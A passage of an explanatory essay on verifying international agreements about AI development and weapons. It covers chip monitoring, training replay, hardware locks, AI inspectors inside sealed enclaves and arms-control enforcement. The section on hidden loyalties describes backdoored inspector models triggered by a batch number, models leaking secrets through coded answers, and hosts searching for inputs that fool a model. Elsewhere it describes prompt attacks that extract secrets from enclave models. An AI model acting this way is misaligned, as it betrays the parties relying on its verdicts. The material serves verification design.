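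Another option is to limit the traffic instead of reading it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer customers' questions, because a thousand words of text take only a few kilobytes. But several groups training a model with 100 billion weights together would normally have to repeatedly exchange a correction for every weight, or about 200 gigabytes each time at two bytes per correction. This method needs no access to the host's code, but it becomes weaker as researchers find ways to train models with less communication.

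Sensors can also measure a chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. They would show the inspector much less than a tap would, which reassures the host but makes the results less precise. Baker and colleagues list three possible signs of secret work: the declared work takes longer than it should, the chips use more power than the declared work needs, or the pattern of measurements doesn't fit that work.

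### Repeating a sample of the training

Sensors can't establish that the host trained the model it declared. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check this, and much of the later work started from his proposal. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The host would later hand over the saved weights, data and code, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether one saved version led to the next. The fingerprints would commit the host to the weights saved during training, so it could not invent a different history afterwards.

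*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for work on this scale. He proposed repeating the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could share control of such a cluster. The inspector would supply and operate the computers. The host would control the room around them, block radio signals, search people as they left, and ensure that only an agreed amount of information came out.

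The cluster could be fairly small. Suppose 10,000 chips trained a model for 100 days, and the inspector divides the run into 10,000 stretches of about 14 minutes. A cluster of 100 similar chips would need a day to repeat one stretch, so it could check 100 stretches in 100 days. If 3% of all the stretches were false, a random sample of 100 would include at least one false stretch about 95% of the time.

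The repeated results may not match exactly, even if the host is honest. Chips round off numbers as they go, so the order of calculations can affect the answer. If a chip rounds to whole numbers after every step, 100 plus 0.4 plus 0.4 gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1, and the total is 101. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, which a dishonest host could try to exploit.

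A host might also construct a plausible training history for a model it trained differently. In another 2023 paper, on proofs of training data, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud looked for ways to catch this. In one test, they used the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen. If a saved model shows no such improvement on the declared data, the host may not have trained on that data. They also had the developer commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, which leaves less room to search for a convenient false history. Baker and colleagues still list detecting data and code designed to fool these checks as an unsolved problem.

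### An account of 10,000 chips

Once inspectors have confirmed the declared work, they need to know whether the chips had time for anything else. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The host declares a single training run that lasted 100 days and used 40% of this capacity. Chips never reach 100% in practice because they spend some time waiting for data, but the inspectors believe a skilled team could have reached 50%.

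| | Share of capacity | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Most the chips could plausibly have done | 50% | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Declared training run | 40% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Unexplained | 10% | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |

The host may simply have written inefficient code, but the unexplained 9 × 10²⁴ operations are as many as 2,000 of the chips would perform if they worked on a secret project for the whole 100 days. The total is close to 10²⁵, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of a possible initial limit on training.

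Power meters could reduce the uncertainty. Suppose a chip uses 600 watts at 40% of capacity and 700 watts at 50%. The data centre's chips would then use six megawatts if the declaration was true and seven if the host had added secret work. An ordinary meter could detect that difference. The host might reply that its training run needed an unusual amount of power. Inspectors could test this claim by running part of the run on the trusted cluster and measuring the power used there.

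The same percentage error matters more at larger sites. With 100,000 chips, an unexplained 10% would come to about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the declared run in the example. Inspectors would need much more precise measurements at the largest data centres, or the treaty would need a limit high enough to allow for the error.

### Hidden chips

An account of known data centres is of little use if the host has another one hidden underground. Satellites may spot a large building or its cooling equipment, but a state could disguise the building, put it underwater or spread the chips over many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could count the chips on arrival, check random samples later and use cameras to check that nobody removes them. Unlike most of the technical proposals,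 this could begin immediately if states agreed to let inspectors in.

Chips could also help prove where they are. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must have come from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The host can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but it can't make the signal travel faster. If the host extracted the chip's private key, however, another machine near the server could send the reply instead.

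Smuggling is one reason such checks might be useful. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At $30,000 per chip, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips, enough for three data centres like the one in the example.

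### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers and place the newer versions of FlexHEG in the second. In principle, inspectors could use any one layer to make all the checks, and a failure in one would not necessarily affect the others.

| Layer | Source of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the chips' work | Inspectors must trust very complex chips |
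| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Physical measurements and repeated work | Imprecise, and likely to need a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report a violation | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Employees who contradict themselves or one another | Some people lie well |
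| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states may be unable to check the evidence |

If three layers each missed 30% of violations for unrelated reasons, fewer than 3% of violations would escape all three. The human layers can also expose attempts to defeat the technical ones, because someone has to design the false records or open the enclosures.

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would be 18%. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over some of the work on such projects, which would leave fewer people to report a violation.

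These six layers are largely a plan. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found plausible answers to every evasion method they identified, but theoretical answers may fail against a state that spends years looking for a way around them. They warn that opponents will probably be able to evade the technical layers until much more research, construction and deliberate testing has been done.

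### What exists in late 2026

Some components are already in use. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were using the enclaves in existing chips to produce signed records of how a model was trained. Such records may be reliable enough for a domestic regulator, but probably not for checking on a state that has physical access to the chips.

Petrie and Aarne also mention an early FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. The prototype is far from a sealed device that can count operations across thousands of chips, and there is no public sign that anyone has built such a device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no prototype exists for a related idea, which would require several parties to approve a training run with cryptographic keys. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they studied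 needed years of research. In July 2026, an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools of this kind.

Rules on chip location are closer to taking effect. The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion to a forbidden destination. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report about what Nvidia, a member of the association, told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill. Foster said the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

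The bill might not require the chips to report anything themselves. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead. She objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to bring the chips back before a visit. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but her point about surprise is consistent with experience from other inspections.

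Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress still has to pass. If passed, the law would help to establish only where exported chips are. It would not let China inspect American data centres, or let either government learn what the other's chips had computed.

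### Foreign hardware, old chips and cheaper training

A state may not trust a monitoring device if a rival designed or manufactured it. China could suspect that an American guarantee processor would steal its models, and the United States could suspect that a Chinese one would sign false records. Each side could take apart random samples and check them against the public design. The enclosure could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept matching results from any two, so that one compromised processor could not decide the result.

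These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it. No guarantee processor could be as easy to check as the 500-part information barrier for warheads, and AI chips are even harder to check. Their manufacturers have strong reasons to put speed before security, and hardware faults often can't be repaired after sale. These are good reasons to keep the monitoring equipment separate from the chip.

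Replacing old chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million Nvidia H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Adding taps or sensors should be cheaper, but putting one on every chip could mean making and installing millions of them. States could save money by putting one on each rack instead, if they accepted less precise results.

A more lasting difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so any fixed limit gradually permits more dangerous models. If the number needed halved every year, then in three years the 9 × 10²⁴ unexplained operations in the example would achieve as much as about 7 × 10²⁵ do today. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest having experts regularly lower the limit, using tests of what new models can do. But a lower limit brings smaller data centres under inspection and makes every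 measurement error more serious.

Baker and colleagues accept that a limit on computing probably can't prevent a particular capability forever. They see inspection mainly as a way to watch the most advanced models and to prepare defences before others can build similar models. States could gain more time by also restricting chip production, but this would considerably burden everyone who uses chips for harmless purposes.

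Small secret clusters become a greater threat for the same reason. Scher and Thiergart warn that several distant groups of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. Tracking chips from the factory would help, because a state would still have to obtain thousands of them secretly. It would help less if the state used ordinary consumer hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open whether such hardware could be used to violate an agreement.

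### Hardware that can stop a chip

A device that sits between a chip and the outside world can block the chip's work as well as record it. Petrie and colleagues present this as an advantage, because terrorists may not care about punishment and powerful states may be able to resist it. A FlexHEG could stop a training run that exceeded the limit, or require a licence that expired after a few months. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" combining such locks with export controls and limits on chip production.

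The same lock could harm people who had broken no rule. A government might switch off a rival's data centres during a trade dispute or threaten a company that criticised it. A hacker who found a flaw in the licensing system could disable hospitals, banks and research centres that depended on the chips. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) lists the owner's trust and the absence of secret surveillance among the requirements for the technology, but any design that lets outsiders stop the chip takes some control away from its owner.

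In the FlexHEG design, the part that destroys a chip after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. Changes to the rules would need signatures from several parties. If three of five states had to sign, for example, no two states could impose a new rule on the others.

If the chips stop working without regular updates, an option that Petrie and colleagues suggest, three of the five states could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. Requiring four signatures would make it harder to impose a bad rule, but any two states could then block an update. If a missed update left the old rules in force, no group could cause a shutdown this way, but a state could then refuse an update that closed a security hole.

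States could instead accept only equipment that reports on a chip's use without restricting it. Baker and colleagues mention a licensing system in which the host issues its own licences and the inspector can see but not veto them. The host would still need to know that a later update could not let the monitor block the chip's use, especially since a FlexHEG update can change who has to approve the next one. A power meter gives the inspector much less information, but if it has no connection to the chip's controls, no update can make it switch the chip off.

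## AI inspectors that see everything and report one finding

Power meters, proofs and fingerprints work only when the question is exact. A program can check whether a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, or whether a DNA order matches a list, because someone can specify every step in advance. Nobody can do this for the question "Is this laboratory making a weapon?" because the answer depends on the laboratory's purpose, which an inspector has to infer from how its purchases, staff, equipment and results fit together.

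An inspector who replaces the question with several exact ones may leave out one that matters. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who wants a forklift truck. The seller proves that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds and uses hardly any petrol, but the item is an elephant, and the buyer never thought to ask how much water it drinks. An inspector who asked only about anthrax and large fermentation tanks could clear a laboratory that was making a different agent in small tanks. Someone who could see the whole laboratory would know what else to ask.

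A human expert could read all the host's records and make the judgement, but could not forget the secrets in them. An AI model could read the same records inside a sealed machine, release one finding and keep no memory of the rest.

### Drexler's design

Drexler sketches a system of this kind for detecting plans for hijackings, bombs and biological attacks inside a country. In a search for one secret weapons programme among 10,000 laboratories, it would work roughly like this:

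1. The laboratories' purchase records, experiment logs and sensor readings go into a computer system behind an information boundary, where no human investigator can read them directly.
2. AI models inside the boundary search the records for signs of a weapons programme and may follow any clue.
3. The models may report only specific threats, for example a laboratory's registration number and the type of weapon they suspect. The clues stay inside.
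4. Human investigators may then ask about that case. A filter rejects questions about anything else, and a query budget limits how many they can ask.
5. If the answers provide substantial evidence of a serious threat, the investigators gain access to more of the records. Drexler compares this step to a subpoena.
6. Officials who can act on the threat receive the relevant information.

Several parties would hold the keys for sensitive steps, so no agency could approve them alone, and overseers could withdraw an agency's access if it abused the system. Drexler also suggests time windows. The system might open only the last few months of records, which would stop a later government from searching through people's pasts. For military secrets, it could instead open only older records, so a navy could withhold its ships' positions from auditors until the ships had moved.

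Most of these controls already exist separately. Drexler cites banks that search anonymised transactions for fraud and census offices that restrict queries. He accepts that a large system would be harder to build, run reliably and trust. His sketch leaves open how much evidence is "substantial" and who holds the keys, the two questions governments would probably argue about most.

The fifth step needs particular care, because a system that exaggerates threats gives its operators more access. If the models raised 500 false alarms a year and each one led investigators to open a different laboratory's records, they would have opened all 10,000 laboratories' records within 20 years. A yearly limit on openings would slow this, but could also prevent investigators from following up a real alarm.

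### Bostrom's freedom tags

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a much more intrusive form of automated monitoring in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He asked what a society would need if a new technology let almost anyone destroy a city. If one person in a million wanted to do so and no punishment could deter them, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide.

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI programs analyse the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to a monitoring station. An officer there watches the footage and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation requires them. Other software and people watch the officers. Bostrom calculated that at about $140 per person per year, the system would cost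 less than 1% of the world's economic output.

He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what protection against such a technology would require. In the paper, he warns that the same system could help a despotic government survive a rebellion, and that people who knew they were always being recorded might stop saying anything unconventional.

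Both designs let software see much more than any person does. But Drexler's design limits how much people can ask to see, while the officers in Bostrom's scenario see whatever the software flags as suspicious. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer only once in ten years, officers would still watch more than two million innocent people a day.

A query budget would prevent this, but it would mean ignoring some alarms. Drexler's approach therefore suits threats that take weeks or months to prepare, because investigators have time to start with narrow questions and widen the search. It would be a poor defence against a weapon that someone could make in an afternoon. Neither system would stop a government from building a weapon if that government controlled the monitoring. Bostrom thought dangers from states would require strong global governance.

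### How much a yes or no gives away

A sealed room protects the secrets in the host's records only if the answers that leave the room don't together reveal them. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which is enough to halve the number of possibilities. If a host keeps a missile at one of about a million sites, and the inspector may ask any yes-or-no question about its location, about 20 answers are enough to find it.

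| Questions answered | Sites where the missile could be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

An attacker would still have far too many targets after five questions, but could bomb them all after 15. The query budget therefore matters as much as the sealed room, and it has to cover the whole life of the treaty. Five questions a year add up to 20 in four years, unless the host moves the missile and makes the old answers useless. Ten allied states with two questions each could pool their answers and find the missile at once.

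The choice of question matters too. If the inspector expects a "yes" with probability *p*, the answer gives on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A question that divides the map in half has a *p* of 0.5 and gives a full bit. If the inspector thinks that one laboratory in 1,000 is making a weapon, the answer to "Is this laboratory making a weapon?" gives only about 0.011 bits on average, so it would take nearly 90 such answers to match one about the map. A "yes" would give about ten bits, but this is the information the treaty is meant to provide. A filter that accepts only the treaty's question can therefore protect the host better than a budget alone.

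Longer reports are much riskier. Naming one site in a million takes 20 bits, while a page of ordinary text can hold thousands. A reply's timing can also convey another ten bits if it can arrive at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments.

### Models in place of cryptography

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model where a cryptographic protocol would otherwise need a trusted third party. The two sides agree on the model, its instructions, the data it may receive and the answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company protects its customers' data. The model examines the company's code, which the regulator never sees, and may answer only "YES" or "NO", with "YES" meaning that a break-in would endanger customers.

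This requires a model that is good enough at the task, does what both sides expect, and keeps nothing from one case to the next. It also requires a system that enforces the agreed rules and lets both sides check that it has. Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind judged that these requirements could be only partly met in early 2025. To show what meeting them fully might look like, they imagine building an openly available model directly into hardware. The parties would X-ray the hardware and compare it with the blueprints, run it in an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and switch it off to erase its memory.

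A cryptographic protocol comes with a mathematical proof of what it protects. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees would be weaker, partly because instructions in ordinary language are too imprecise for such a proof. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, on a problem with a definite answer. It had to check whether a colouring of a network's points in three colours gave connected points different colours. The model was right only 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct colourings.

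Current models are far more capable, and the researchers found that models of that time more often wrote a correct program for the check. A more lasting problem is that the researchers could count the errors only because they knew the right answers, and nobody has such answers for secret weapons laboratories.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built what they describe as the first working system of this kind. They ran three openly available models, each with seven to nine billion weights, inside an enclave. The models answered questions about private documents and databases and found what several private lists had in common. The secrets were details such as names, places and dates.

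When the researchers used prompts designed to extract these details, the unprotected models revealed them in 49% to 100% of cases. The researchers then trained the models to resist such prompts and added a second model to check every answer and rewrite any that revealed a secret. This reduced the rate to between 0% and 4%. The system also generates a fixed amount of text for each answer, so its timing does not reveal the length of the reply.

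This is a large improvement, but repeated questions can still defeat the protections. If each hostile question had an independent 4% chance of success, 17 of them would have an even chance of extracting at least one secret. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers used software to label the secrets and could not count leaks of details it missed. They did not test attacks on the enclave itself. Each check also added 8.6 seconds to an answer that otherwise took two or three, and a rewrite added another 29.4 seconds.

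Large databases are a further obstacle. An outsider who can see which records a machine reads may be able to work out what it is looking for, so Duddu and He's system reads every record in the same order for every question. This cut an observer's chance of picking out a relevant record from 63% to 5%. But at two seconds a record, reading a million records would take 23 days. Duddu and He consider the method impractical for more than 100,000 records, and Drexler's design might have to search many times that number.

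### Agents that bargain inside an enclave

An inventor who shows an invention to an investor risks that the investor will copy it and pay nothing. Stephenson and colleagues propose that each side send an AI agent into an enclave, where the investor's agent can examine the whole invention. If the agents agree on a price, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything.

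Suppose the invention is worth $10 million with the investor's help and $4 million without it. In the paper's mathematical model, the agents divide the extra $6 million equally, so the inventor receives $7 million and the investor gains $3 million. Without the enclave, the inventor would reveal nothing and there would be no deal. Rival states might make a similar exchange, in which one opens its laboratory records to the other's agent and sanctions end if the agent finds no weapon.

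This is a theoretical result, and it assumes that the enclave is secure enough for the secret. To make theft harder, Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among hardware providers so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If each has an independent chance *p* of exposure, and exposure costs each of them a penalty *C*, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

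*kC* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] ÷ (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With three providers, a 50% chance of exposure for each and a penalty of $10 million, the limit is $210 million. That would cover many inventions, but a rival's warhead design or list of targets could be worth much more. A government that ordered the theft could also protect the providers from the penalty.

The paper also allows for mistakes by the agents. The investor can limit how much its agent overpays by setting a maximum budget. An inspection has no similar limit on the damage from a mistake, because an overlooked weapon could destroy a city.

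*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) examines how agents respond to evidence that their enclave is secure. An agent that accepted false evidence might disclose everything to a machine the other side could read.

### Hidden loyalties and staged evidence

Attestation can establish which model examined the records, but not what the model learned in training. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for back doors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. Suppose a developer has trained a model to clear any laboratory whose records contain a certain eight-digit batch number. There are 100 million possible numbers, so even a million tests with different numbers would have only a 1% chance of including the right one.

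A disloyal model could also leak the host's secrets through the answers it is allowed to give. It could answer 20 questions according to a secret code instead of the evidence, and so tell its developer which of a million sites held the missile. The query filter would not catch this, because every question would be legitimate.

Both sides would therefore want to examine the model closely, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that anyone with a copy of a model can search privately for inputs that fool it. If the model recognised falsified records 99% of the time and its errors were independent, a host that tried 500 different versions would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that passed, which it would then submit.

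Inspectors could make this harder by requiring the host to commit to its records every day, before it can prepare a convincing false history. They could also compare the records with evidence from suppliers or from sensors that sign their readings. Another option is to choose the model by lot at the last moment, from several that both sides have examined. This would probably work less well than the random choice of detectors in a warhead inspection, because inputs that fool one model often fool others. The model can read only the records behind the boundary, which may not include those of a secret second laboratory.

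### Joint training and inspecting the inspector

Rival states could train the model together, with each side reviewing the other's training data. They could also repeat random parts of the training to confirm that nobody had altered it. This would prevent either side from secretly replacing the model, but each could still try to hide a trigger in the data it supplied. No rival governments seem to have trained a model this way.

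Each side could instead bring its own model and have both examine the same records. The host's model could block every alarm if both models had to agree, while the inspector's model could raise alarms at will if one were enough. Using a neutral third model to settle disagreements would again require a model that both sides trusted. Separate models would be more useful if a disagreement only led people to look more closely.

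Drexler argues that openness about how a monitoring system works can help distrustful parties trust it. The parties could also test the model during normal use by mixing invented cases with real ones. If the model caught all 300 invented weapons laboratories in a test, they could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of similar cases. The test would not find a back door unless one of the cases contained the trigger, and a capable model might distinguish the invented cases from real ones.

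Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could examine private code or another model and give users a "soft guarantee" about it. But somebody would have to check the public model too, which is the recursive oversight problem again.

### Contesting the verdict

Suppose the model reports a weapon and the host denies it. Other governments have not seen the evidence and may not be allowed to. With attestations like those in Duddu and He's system, they could confirm that the agreed model had read the committed records and produced that answer, but not that the answer was right. Running the same model again would probably repeat any mistake.

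An innocent host could clear itself by opening its records, but that would expose the secrets the system was supposed to protect. A guilty host could blame a software error, and its allies might believe it. A state with good reasons to suspect the host would find a "no" just as hard to challenge.

One answer is to let a few experts acceptable to both sides read the evidence in a building the host controls. They would learn some secrets, but only in disputed cases. A treaty could also treat the model's finding as a reason to send inspectors rather than as proof of a violation. This seems safer, because the model can be wrong. It would suit the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already allows challenge inspections, better than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

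### The American proposal of 2025

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would bring countries together to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025) reports that he planned to meet other leaders about the project. The announcement seemed to be a major change after more than two decades of American opposition to verification, but The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) points out that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance.

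*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the proposal "brilliant". Specialists disagreed about how much AI could help, but none expected it to solve the problem alone. Some increasingly doubt that anyone can verify the convention at all, because legitimate research can look so much like weapons work. Even a better AI model could not tell the two apart if they left identical records.

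Fluegel urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening rather than a technical plan. He suggested more modest uses for AI, such as searching public information for hints of secret programmes and helping poorer countries with the voluntary reports that the convention's members exchange. When he wrote in December 2025, he knew of no action since the speech and feared the administration might abandon the idea.

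There may have been some progress since then. *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay in the personal newsletter Malone News, claims that the State Department has described specific uses of AI at meetings in Geneva, and expects the initiative to be prominent at the next review conference. This is weak evidence of official plans. The essay favours continuous analysis of public DNA databases, scientific papers, DNA orders, financial records and environmental sensors. Such a system could look for undeclared programmes without entering a laboratory, whereas Drexler's sealed room can't do this unless it receives the laboratory's records. But the essay demonstrates the method on the disputed origin of COVID-19, where nobody can check whether the system's answer is right.

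## Whether a state with strong defences can still be inspected

A host that no longer fears attack has less reason to hand its records to an inspector, whether human or AI. Imagine a state whose shield stops almost every missile, aircraft and cyberattack. The argument that nobody could usefully inspect it runs as follows:

1. Other states can no longer back their demands with a threat to bomb or invade.
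2. The host can develop a forbidden weapon behind the shield without anyone outside noticing.
3. Inspectors would learn things that could help an enemy get through the shield.
4. The host will therefore refuse inspections, or accept only those that are sure to find nothing.

No state has a shield that could stop a large nuclear attack. The nearest equivalent is a nuclear arsenal, which protects its owner by threatening retaliation. The United States and Russia have been too dangerous to attack for decades, yet they accepted inspections under New START, so strong defences don't always rule out inspection. But Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts, and nobody could force it to let inspectors back in.

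### Penalties that don't involve force

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that catching a violator achieves little unless the violator then suffers for it. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) examines four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the balance that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring that balance. He developed the argument in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

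Fred Iklé was already thinking in 1961 about a violator that nobody could safely attack. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), the defence analyst Brad Roberts points out that the prospect of mutual nuclear destruction had ruled out punitive military action. Iklé therefore had to look for other penalties, and he was pessimistic about most of them. He thought world opinion would soon move on from a violation. He expected sanctions to influence cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and he thought the injured state might drop them to protect policies it considered more important.

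Restoring the military balance is also a weak deterrent. Suppose undetected cheating is worth 10 points to the host and inspectors catch cheating 70% of the time. If other states only cancel out the host's gains, a host that is caught is no worse off than before, and cheating is worth three points on average. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." To make cheating a losing bet, the penalty would have to leave a host that is caught more than 4.3 points worse off than before it cheated. Iklé wanted states to show in advance that they would make a "double sacrifice" after a violation, by spending more on defence and accepting the risk of a fiercer arms race.

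A shield makes some of these measures less useful. A rival can answer forbidden missiles with missiles of its own, but the host won't worry much about missiles it can shoot down, so the rival would have to find a way through the shield or build a comparable one. Matching a violation is also a poor response when the injured state doesn't want the weapons. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and Roberts thought Russian cheating would not lead it to rebuild them. Vaccines, protective equipment and other defences are a more plausible response.

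Other states can also exclude the violator from trade or withhold technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bars the sale of certain chemicals to states that stay outside it. Such measures can hurt a state that relies on imported chips, medicines or machine tools, even if its interceptors are excellent. They matter much less to a state that can make these things itself, and a state able to build a near-perfect shield probably has a strong industry.

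The historical record is only somewhat encouraging. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* compares four violations: German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles, a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the weapons programmes of Iraq and North Korea. The Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear warheads, is the closest of these to a state with strong defences. Its radar violated a 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and after six years of diplomatic pressure the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take it down.

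By then the Soviet Union had a new leader who wanted better relations with the West. Roberts found few cases in which a violator returned to compliance without a change of regime. Robert Gallucci, an American negotiator, credited sanctions with helping to bring about the 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea, but North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. It has since kept its arsenal despite much heavier sanctions.

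The states that would have to impose the penalties may not care enough to do so. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments in Iraq's. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is generally sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. Peaceful penalties may therefore be enough to stop a cautious host that values its trade, but they are unlikely to stop a self-sufficient one whose ruler badly wants the weapon.

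### How much warning inspectors can give

Missile defences don't by themselves hide what a state is doing. Satellites could still photograph its territory unless the state shot them down or moved its work underground. Missile defences also wouldn't stop people from leaving the country and revealing what they knew. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and outsiders discovered it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

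But strong defences do let a state close its borders, turn away inspectors and ban foreign aircraft at less risk. How much it can then hide depends on the weapon. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships by treaty without any inspections, because battleships took years to build in dockyards where spies could see them. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, and states don't want to give up the civilian ones.

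The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on how long it runs as well as how visible it is. If each monthly inspection has an independent 20% chance of finding the programme, the chance of missing it for *n* months is 0.8^*n*. Inspectors would have about a 93% chance of finding a programme that takes 12 months, but only about a 49% chance of finding one that takes three.

In these figures, a discovery on the last day counts as a success, although it would come too late to prevent the weapon. If other states need six months to respond, for example to produce a vaccine or strengthen their own defences, inspectors have to find the programme at least six months before it ends.

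| Breakout time | Chance of finding the programme before it ends | Chance of finding it at least six months before |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 99.5% | 98% |
| 12 months | 93% | 74% |
| 6 months | 74% | 0% |
| 3 months | 49% | 0% |

Strong defences can make inspections less useful even if the defences hide nothing. A state that could bomb another's weapons plant might need only a few days' warning. If the defences rule out bombing, the remaining responses take months or years, and the same inspections may no longer give enough notice.

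If each weekly inspection still had a 20% chance of finding the programme, thirteen inspections over three months would have a 94% chance of finding it, but they would also expose more of the host's secrets. Other states could also prepare their responses in advance so that they needed less warning. For example, keeping vaccine factories ready for an unknown virus costs money every year but shortens a six-month delay.

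All these figures assume that the inspectors visit the right place and that their errors are unrelated. If there is a 50% chance that the 12-month programme is at a site they never visit, their chance of finding it falls from 93% to 47%, and more visits to the same sites cannot raise it above 50%.

### When inspections give away too much

A host that is not cheating may still refuse inspections to protect its security. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that the host is complying (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information against the host than keep to the deal (the security requirement).

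Their mathematical model has a host, which may arm in secret, and an inspecting state. In each period, the inspecting state either offers to divide what the two are disputing or starts a conflict, which could mean war, sanctions or an arms race. The host decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. It may then spend *k* on arming, which succeeds in that period with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the inspecting state detects it with probability τ, and inspections raise τ. Under a deal, the inspecting state makes more generous offers, and it withdraws them if it catches the host arming.

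Suppose first that inspections reveal nothing of military value. The host will then keep to the deal if

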